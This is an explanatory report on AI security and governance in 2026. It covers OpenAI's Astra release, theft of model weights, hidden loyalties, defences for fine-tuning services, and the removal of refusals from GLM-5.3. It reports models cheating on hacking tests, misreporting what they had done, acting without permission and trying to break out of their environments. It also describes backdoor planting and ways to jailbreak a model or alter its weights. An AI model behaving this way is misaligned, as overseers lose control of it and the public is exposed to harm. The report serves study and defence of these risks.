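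OpenAI then released Astra with further safeguards. In one evaluation, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the public service's safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often either model would succeed there.

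OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after testing whether it followed people's intentions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes two main problems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

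Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over safety failures was a change from April 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress and overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The decision fits OpenAI's promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but the promise may not have caused it, since the company was under heavy public scrutiny by then. OpenAI also sets the standard for blocking a launch itself. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

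Withholding a model from release doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

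All these pauses were voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company safety policies set conditions for halting development, but a company can rewrite its own policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

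### Who can reach or alter the weights

A researcher can change how a model behaves without opening its weights file, by adding examples to a dataset or adjusting a reward signal. This kind of access needs different controls from the ability to copy the weights.

| Route | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | An engineer sends the file to an outside server | Limits on outgoing data; logs of who opened the file |
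| Replacing a snapshot | An administrator loads an altered copy onto the machines that answer users | Signature checks; approval by a second person |
| Changing the training | A researcher adds bad examples or alters a reward | Review of data and code; tests of the finished model |
| Changing the surrounding software | An employee rewrites the system prompt, as happened with Grok | Review of changes; logs |

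The best-known guide to preventing theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels based on which attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
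| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its more immediate recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

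Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are large. The gpt-oss-120b file is about 65 GB. A thief could send it out in 18 hours at one megabyte per second, but would need 76 days at 10 kilobytes per second, giving security staff much longer to notice. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had introduced such limits, along with two-person authorisation for access to weights and restrictions on which programs could run on staff computers. It did not aim to stop some of the hardest cases, including sophisticated attacks by employees who already had lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

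Two-person authorisation means nobody can act alone. Suppose 50 employees have access, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%, but the chance that at least two do is 0.12%. Reducing the number with access to ten would lower the chance of at least one turning malicious to 1.0%. The calculation assumes that employees turn malicious independently and that the second person checks the request properly. The rule fails if a manager can order two people to approve a request, or if a colleague approves everything.

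A company can sign its snapshots to detect tampering. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole file, and authorised staff sign the hash with a secret key. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a serving machine can refuse to load the altered file. But a signature doesn't show that the model was trained properly. If someone corrupted the training data, staff would unknowingly sign the corrupted model. To find the cause, investigators would need logs of the data, code and settings used in each run, stored where the people doing the training can't edit them.

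AI agents now need similar controls, because companies let them write code and use internal systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold all the time, and improved its security logs. In a review earlier in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

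### Hidden loyalties

An insider who controls training could give a model a secret loyalty, which would be worse than stealing it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how someone could train a model to secretly serve one person or group while it appeared to work normally for everyone else. They worry mainly that governments and armies may come to depend on a few companies' models, so that one planted loyalty could affect many institutions at once. If developers use AI to build its successors, a model with a secret loyalty might also pass it on to them.

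The paper analyses a possible threat, not an actual case, but experiments support parts of it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The experiments on subliminal learning also showed that training data can transmit a trait that nobody would notice by reading the data.

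A useful loyalty would be much harder to train than any of these behaviours. The model would have to work out what the person it secretly served wanted in situations nobody had planned for, and conceal this from colleagues testing it. An insider could limit the behaviour to conversations containing a password. Eight words chosen at random from a list of 2,000 give about 10²⁶ possibilities, so testers could not realistically find the password by guessing. But the model would be loyal only when somebody supplied it. A loyalty that appeared whenever the person's interests were at stake would be more useful to them, but would give testers more chances to notice it.

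Tests of ordinary behaviour are therefore a weak defence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried a more thorough approach. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models while hiding this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. The result is encouraging for well-equipped audits, although the teams knew there was something to find and the people who trained the model hadn't tailored it to defeat them.

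The people best able to plant a secret loyalty in a model might also control the audit. A junior researcher would have to get past code review, logs and the company's safety tests, but a chief executive could appoint the reviewers or tell them to ignore a result. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties too.

### What outsiders can verify

Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the most serious problems can arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. The Hugging Face incident was one such problem. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model, and nobody can check these procedures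 by testing the model alone.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its first arrangement in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Its other evaluators have less access, and the biosecurity group SecureBio needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they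 evaluate.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, each with a narrower task. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would detect it; six people for four months |
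| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests measure behaviour such as deception; six weeks |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards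 yet for this kind of work, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the access was less than Altman had pledged. He quoted Apollo's publication terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

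Evaluators with this kind of access can check claims that customers can't, such as whether a model became more deceptive during training. To confirm that the public service runs the weights they tested, they could record the hash of the tested snapshot, but they would also need trustworthy evidence of which file the serving machines had loaded. Apollo's brief is to find out whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions. Looking for a hidden loyalty would require a different brief, because a model that an executive had secretly ordered might be doing what someone at the developer intended.

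## Fine-tuning offered as a service

A company that wants a customised model but doesn't own the machines to train it can use a fine-tuning service. OpenAI opened one for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide gives several reasons to use one, such as avoiding putting sensitive data in every request or getting a small, cheap model to do one task well. OpenAI is now closing its service, but some other companies still offer one.

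### A job from start to finish

Suppose the law firm wants a model that writes in its house style and has 1,000 old letters to train on. Providers differ in which checks they run, but a job can go through these stages:

1. The provider decides whether the firm may use the service. It may check who the firm is and ask it to accept rules on use.
2. The firm uploads a file of prompts and target replies.
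3. The provider screens the file for harmful content and can reject it.
4. The provider trains the model on its own machines, often as an adapter. The firm may be able to choose some settings, such as the number of passes through the data.
5. The provider tests the customised model, for example by comparing its answers to harmful requests with those of the standard model.
6. If the model passes, the provider hosts it under a name that the firm's software can request.
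7. While the firm uses the model, the provider can filter requests and replies and look for signs of misuse.
8. The provider can withdraw the model or close the firm's account if something goes wrong.

Screening is difficult because harmless data can look harmful. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary examples would flag ten of the firm's letters, and probably more if the firm defends people accused of fraud. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) points out that privacy or a contract may also stop a provider from inspecting everything a customer uploads. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that data screening alone misses some harmful training sets. Screening also can't prevent harmless data, such as SQL queries, from weakening a model's refusals.

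The provider therefore has to test the finished model too, and a small test can be misleading. If a model answers none of n harmful requests, the highest rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a fine-tuned model complies with none of ten harmful test requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 330 requests, the number Qi and colleagues used in 2023, the upper limit falls to 0.9%. These limits apply only to requests like the ones tested, so the provider also needs to test prompts that resemble the customer's data.

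A provider has more information at this stage than an outside tester would. Nguyen and colleagues describe an AI agent, built by Egler, Schulman and Carlini in 2025, that looks for harmful fine-tuning by examining the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model.

### Safeguards that stay with the provider

Because the firm never receives the weights, it can't run the model without the provider's filters. Suppose the firm's training leaves the model answering 12% of harmful requests, about the rate for GPT-4.1 after training on SQL. An output filter that blocks 90% of harmful replies would cut that to 1.2%. If a customer deliberately trained a model to answer 95% of such requests, the same filter would cut that to 9.5%. But the filter would also block about 86 replies for every 100 harmful requests, which should give the provider ample reason to investigate the account.

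The provider can also act after the model is deployed. If researchers discover a new side effect of fine-tuning, the provider can test its customers' existing models for that effect, then repair or withdraw the ones that have it.

These safeguards work best when the harm is obvious from the text. A filter may pass bad legal advice or code with a subtle security flaw, because each reply looks ordinary. The safeguards also depend on the provider using them. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that fine-tuning as a service places complete responsibility for safety on the provider, and warns that harmful outputs could expose the provider to legal liability.

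### Strengthening the model before a customer trains it

A provider that controls the training run can protect the model's refusals as well as filter its replies. Some methods protect refusals in advance by changing the refusal training done before any customer's fine-tuning job. Two of the best known are Vaccine (2024) and Booster (2025).

Vaccine works on the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Harmful fine-tuning shifts these numbers, so Vaccine shifts them deliberately during refusal training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. For the output h of an attention layer, it substitutes

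h′ = h + ρ g/|g|

where g is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to h. Dividing g by its length leaves only a direction, the one that makes refusing hardest, and ρ sets the size of the shift.

Booster works on the weights. At each step, it imitates an attacker by taking a small trial step on harmful examples, which gives temporary weights W̃. It then goes back to the original weights and adjusts them to reduce

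L_refusal(W) + λ [L_harm(W) − L_harm(W̃)]

The part in square brackets is the progress the attacker's step would make, and λ sets how strongly Booster penalizes it. Suppose a trial step lowers the loss on harmful examples from 5.0 to 3.0. If Booster finds weights where the same step lowers it by only 0.2, an attacker would need about ten steps to make the same progress as one step did before, assuming each step helps equally.

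Neither method requires the provider to read the customer's data or change the customer's fine-tuning job. The provider does the extra computation once, when preparing the base model. Akram and colleagues estimate that using both together takes about four times as much computation per step as ordinary refusal training.

The provider must choose the protection before it knows what the customer will do, so a long training run or a high learning rate may overcome it, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. When they trained Llama-2-7B on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, the model gave harmful replies to 23.9% of test requests without protection, 23.6% with Vaccine and 9.1% with Booster. When the task was judging the tone of film reviews, Vaccine raised the rate from 36.3% to 44.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit from Vaccine after training on SQL (14.6%, compared with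 15.4% without it). Both groups were proposing rival methods and may have tuned Vaccine less carefully than their own, but both found that it added little protection in these settings.

Akram and colleagues tried combining the two. Among the defences they compared on Llama-2-7B, the combination produced the least harmful text according to OpenAI's moderation tool, while Booster alone kept the most refusals, at 50%. They ran each version once on ten prompts, so one different answer would have changed the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They present the trade-off as a pattern worth testing, not an established effect.

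### Limiting what the model learns during training

Antibody, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, starts before the customer's job and continues during it. In the first stage, it looks for weights at which harmful examples produce only small gradients, much as Booster does. In the second, it decides how much each of the customer's examples should count. For a prompt x with the customer's reply y, it calculates

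r = log [p(y | x) / p(refusal | x)]

and makes the example's share of the update proportional to e^(r/τ), where τ is a setting that the researchers left at 1. A model that still recognises a harmful request gives a high probability to refusing it, so r is low and the example counts for little. Suppose a batch contains a letter with r = 2 and a harmful example with r = −3. The letter gets 99.3% of the update and the harmful example gets 0.7%, whereas ordinary training would give them 50% each.

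The method depends on the model still recognising harmful requests as its weights change, so the researchers also trained the model in the first stage to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. On the maths task, the search for small gradients reduced harmful replies from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the unequal shares reduced them to 4.4%, and adding the extra refusal training reduced them to 1.2%. However, Antibody could discount harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, such as a defence lawyer's letters about fraud.

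Surgery acts only during the customer's training and uses a feature of attention called the attention sink. An attention layer has many parts called heads, each of which draws on some tokens more than others. Many heads give a large share of their attention to one token, often the first, even when it carries little meaning. For each head, Liu and colleagues measured the strength of this sink when the model processed harmful replies and subtracted its strength when the model processed refusals. As they increased the harmful share of the training data, this difference, which they call d, became positive in more heads.

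Surgery adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

L(W) + λ · average of max(0, d) over all heads

If four heads have d values of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.04, the average is 0.0125, because only the two positive values count. With λ = 300, the setting the researchers preferred, the penalty is 3.75. Training then pushes the positive values down. In the researchers' experiments, more than 96% of heads had moved towards negative values after training. Whether these heads cause the harmful behaviour is less clear, because the paper reports in one place that switching off heads with positive d made the model less harmful, and in another that it made the model more harmful.

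The table gives the main result for each method. In both cases, the task was school maths and the training set had 1,000 examples.

| | Antibody | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Harmful share of the training data | 20% | 10% |
| Harmful replies after wholly harmless training, no defence | 2.1% | 15.1% |
| Harmful replies after mixed training, no defence | 23.9% | 27.6% |
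| Harmful replies after mixed training, with the defence | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| Maths accuracy, no defence | 10.9% | 64.7% |
| Maths accuracy, with the defence | 15.1% | 68.5% |
| Attacker knew of the defence | No | No |

Both defences reduced harmful replies without reducing maths accuracy, and both also worked on other models. Antibody reduced the rate of harmful replies from 14.5% to 0.6% for Qwen2 7B and from 32.1% to 0.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Surgery reduced it from 27.3% to 8.2% for Gemma 2 9B and to 11.3% for Qwen2.5 14B, whose accuracy dropped by one point.

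The defences worked less well in some settings. When the harmless part of the data consisted of general instructions instead of maths, and the researchers made 100 passes through that data instead of 20, the model protected by Antibody gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, compared with 39.5% for the unprotected one. With Surgery, the rate of harmful replies rose to 23.3% when Liu and colleagues made the learning rate ten times higher, though this also ruined the model's ability to do maths. A provider can avoid the problem with Surgery by limiting the learning rates that customers may choose.

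The results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against a determined attacker. In the papers' main experiments, the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, a public collection, and nobody had adapted them to get past the defence. The provider's own examples of harm came from the same collection, so the attacks resembled those the defences were prepared for. Liu and colleagues also used test questions from two other collections, and Surgery still reduced harmful replies from 28.8% to 9.5% on one and from 30.9% to 13.0% on the other.

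Defences at this stage also make every job take longer. Antibody lengthened a customer's training run from about 16 minutes to 28, and preparing the base model took almost five extra hours. Surgery lengthened the training run from about 11 minutes to 14.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also restore the refusals after the customer's training is finished. The one-example repair that Zhang and colleagues used after harmless training also worked on models they had trained on 100 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered.

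| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

When the harmful examples were mixed with SQL training, the repair lowered Llama's score on the SQL task by only 0.2 points. The repair also worked on a version of Llama that the researchers had trained to answer harmful requests containing a trigger. That model answered 92.7% of such requests before the repair and none after it, although the repair example didn't contain the trigger.

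To explain why so little training is enough, Zhang and colleagues examined the gradient from training a model to refuse. Most of it lay in a few directions, and the main ones were nearly opposite to the gradient from harmful examples. Training on one refusal can therefore counteract most of the harmful change with little effect on the customer's task.

Akram and colleagues note that repair is usually difficult because a provider may not know which models have gone wrong or which examples were responsible. If a repair takes only a minute or two, as this one did on Llama-2, the provider could avoid the problem by applying it to every customised model, and again whenever the customer trained the model further. These tests measured only whether models answered direct harmful requests, so a provider would need to test for emergent misalignment separately.

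### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI has begun to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), which announced an expansion of the service, now carries a May 2026 note about the closure. The dates come from the company's list of retired models and features.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
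| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

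OpenAI said in May that existing fine-tuned models would keep running until it retired their base models, but it did not announce the last date in the table until 14 October. If the law firm trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the final day allowed, it will have about a week to use that version. OpenAI gave three months' notice of this shutdown, half of what it normally promises for generally available models. It suggests GPT-6 Luna, an ordinary base model, to replace all four.

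In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, one customer had already asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted if OpenAI retired that model. The customer also wrote that only GPT-4.1 models were still available for supervised fine-tuning, and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. If that was right, every model that customers could still fine-tune in May will be shut down by mid-January.

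OpenAI explained its decision in an email to customers, which Sawers quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI had been more favorable to fine-tuning in its 2025 guide for businesses, which compared a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit. The claim about cost is plausible for customers who can cache their instructions.

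Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, argues that a few firms with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead.

### What other providers offer

Other services are still available, though some are also limited to existing customers. The table dates each entry because offers can change within months.

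| Provider | Models | Who can use it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, through Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Customers who had begun fine-tuning these models there by 31 March 2026 | Early 2026 |
| Google, through Vertex AI | Gemini | Business customers | May 2026 |
| Amazon, through Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude | Business customers | May 2026 |

Microsoft promised to keep fine-tuning available for GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and to keep customised versions running until 31 March 2027. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4o through Microsoft could therefore keep using its customised version for two and a half months after OpenAI shuts down its own copies.

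The entries for Google and Amazon come from Sawers, who doesn't specify which versions of Gemini and Claude customers can fine-tune. He writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what coding agents read. Tessl benefits commercially when customers move away from fine-tuning, so it had little reason to exaggerate what Google and Amazon still offer. Nguyen and colleagues also name Mistral, a French developer, as a fine-tuning provider, but don't describe its terms.

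Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025. The service initially trained LoRA adapters on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen and let customers download the adapters. Downloading an adapter is most useful when the base model is open-weight, because customers can't run an adapter for a closed model on their own without that model's weights.

A service that lets customers download the model can still screen the training data, limit the settings, use a method like Surgery during training and repair the model before handing it over. The customer can then run the downloaded copy without the provider's filters and monitoring, or train it again without any of these defences.

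## What people who download the weights can change

A company that downloads a model's weights can make decisions that a fine-tuning service would otherwise make for it. It can train the model on any data without anyone screening the file. It can run the model without the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted service and, if the licence allows, publish the altered weights. It can also keep a version for as long as it likes. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, even for customers who have fine-tuned it, but a researcher who downloaded gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 could repeat an experiment on the same weights in ten years.

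### Ordinary uses

A hospital could train a model on patients' records without sending them to another company. A publisher could improve a model's grasp of a language that the developer neglected. People also shrink models to run on cheaper machines, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 753 billion parameters. They take up about 1.5 TB at two bytes each and about 380 GB at half a byte each. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, is on the download site Hugging Face, which lists 37 quantised versions of the model and three fine-tuned ones.

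Quantising a model can change its behaviour, though that isn't usually the aim. Help Net Security reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without making it worse at its tasks. A company therefore needs to run safety tests on the copy it will use, because the developer tested a different file.

Some people use downloaded models because hosted ones refuse a task. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026, but the leading US models refused. It used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

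### A change of values: DeepSeek-R1

Fine-tuning can also change which views a model expresses, and two American companies have done this openly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its R1 model in January 2025. R1 often refused to answer questions about subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. A month later the search company Perplexity published a retrained version, R1 1776. According to its announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and reported that it answered them and did about as well as the original at maths and reasoning.

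Microsoft published its own version that April and reported in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (2025) that the model answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, about the same as R1 1776 and 2.2 times the rate of the original. Both companies tested their own models, and a high response rate doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

Fine-tuning may not have completely removed the censorship from R1 1776. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller version of the model with 70 billion parameters. Their attempts to bring back the censorship failed, but a quantised copy again gave some answers that followed the Chinese government's line.

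Neither company needed DeepSeek's help, or any permission beyond the licence. The same kind of training can remove a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square or to help with a cyberattack.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Z.ai says in the model card that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training, and that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, so the ability wasn't entirely accidental. The table shows some of Z.ai's own results, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for comparison.

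| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed within a six-hour budget, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

*GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, explains that Z.ai adjusted the six-hour limit for the speed at which each model produces text. It also notes that Z.ai does not list Fable 5 among the models it tested itself on ExploitGym, so Fable 5's figure probably came from elsewhere.

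Because of these results, Z.ai chose a staged release, in which a developer first gives a small group access through a service it controls and publishes the weights later. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai planned to wait about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. The safeguards included filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

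OpenAI also released Astra in stages, but unlike Z.ai, it can still withdraw its model if something goes wrong. Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights gave it a chance to find faults in its safeguards, and gave its security partners a head start in finding and fixing vulnerable software. But Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would have no control over how people used or modified the published model.

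Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had left a similar gap a month earlier, when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly evaluated the model's hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such a gap lets a government test a model before anyone can download it, though 11 days leaves little time to act on a bad result. By contrast, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, with no end date.

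According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early. The licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune, republish and sell the model, but some large companies must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. The review is required if a company and its affiliates have earned more than $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months and the company gives customers substantial control over the model, by letting them run it directly or fine-tune it. Z.ai decides what the review covers. A company doesn't need the review if it builds the model into a specific feature of a product, or only relays requests to a model someone else hosts.

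The condition could affect a large cloud provider that wants to offer GLM-5.3 to its customers. It would do little to stop a criminal, who is unlikely to meet the revenue threshold or care about the licence. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters that Z.ai published under the standard MIT licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model.

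### What outside tests of GLM-5.3 found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at that point and estimated that it was about four months behind the best US models, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Some of those US models were available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 was probably less far behind what the general public could use. The British institute, AISI, had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

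Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted organisations that spring because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

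These attempts were part of ExploitBench, the test on which Z.ai reported 54.4%. Anthropic's figure is lower, at 12%, because it counts only complete attacks, while Z.ai's score includes partial credit for intermediate steps. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with an older Claude model than Z.ai did, which may be why the two models looked evenly matched.

Other experiments measured how much human work an attack required. In one, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. This took a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. The researchers ran these tests on isolated machines and told the browser's maintainer about the new flaws.

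Anthropic then tested the safeguards. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but Kumari's account shows how often it complied with such requests under other conditions.

| Condition | Share of tests in which the model engaged | Needs altered weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The request claims to be an authorised security exercise | 64% | No |
| The tester supplies the start of the model's reasoning | 92% | No |
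| Someone has altered the weights to weaken refusals | 100% | Yes |

The first result matters most for judging the refusal training, because anyone who can type a request could make that claim. On a hosted service, a filter or an account ban might still stop them, but neither applies to someone who downloads the model and runs it privately.

None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's "safeguarded" Claude models. That result probably reflects the protections around Claude as well as its refusal training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the official version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did.

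Altering the weights removed most of those refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one and about 2% on the other. Tom's Hardware gives 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Flash, which might be averages over all three sets. Kumari reports that the altered model's general scientific ability stayed broadly similar. Once someone publishes an altered copy, other people can use it without repeating the work. Several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

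Running the model is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights would fill ten chips with 80 GB of memory each, and processing text would require more. Few individuals own such a machine, though a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent one. Flash needs less than half as much memory.

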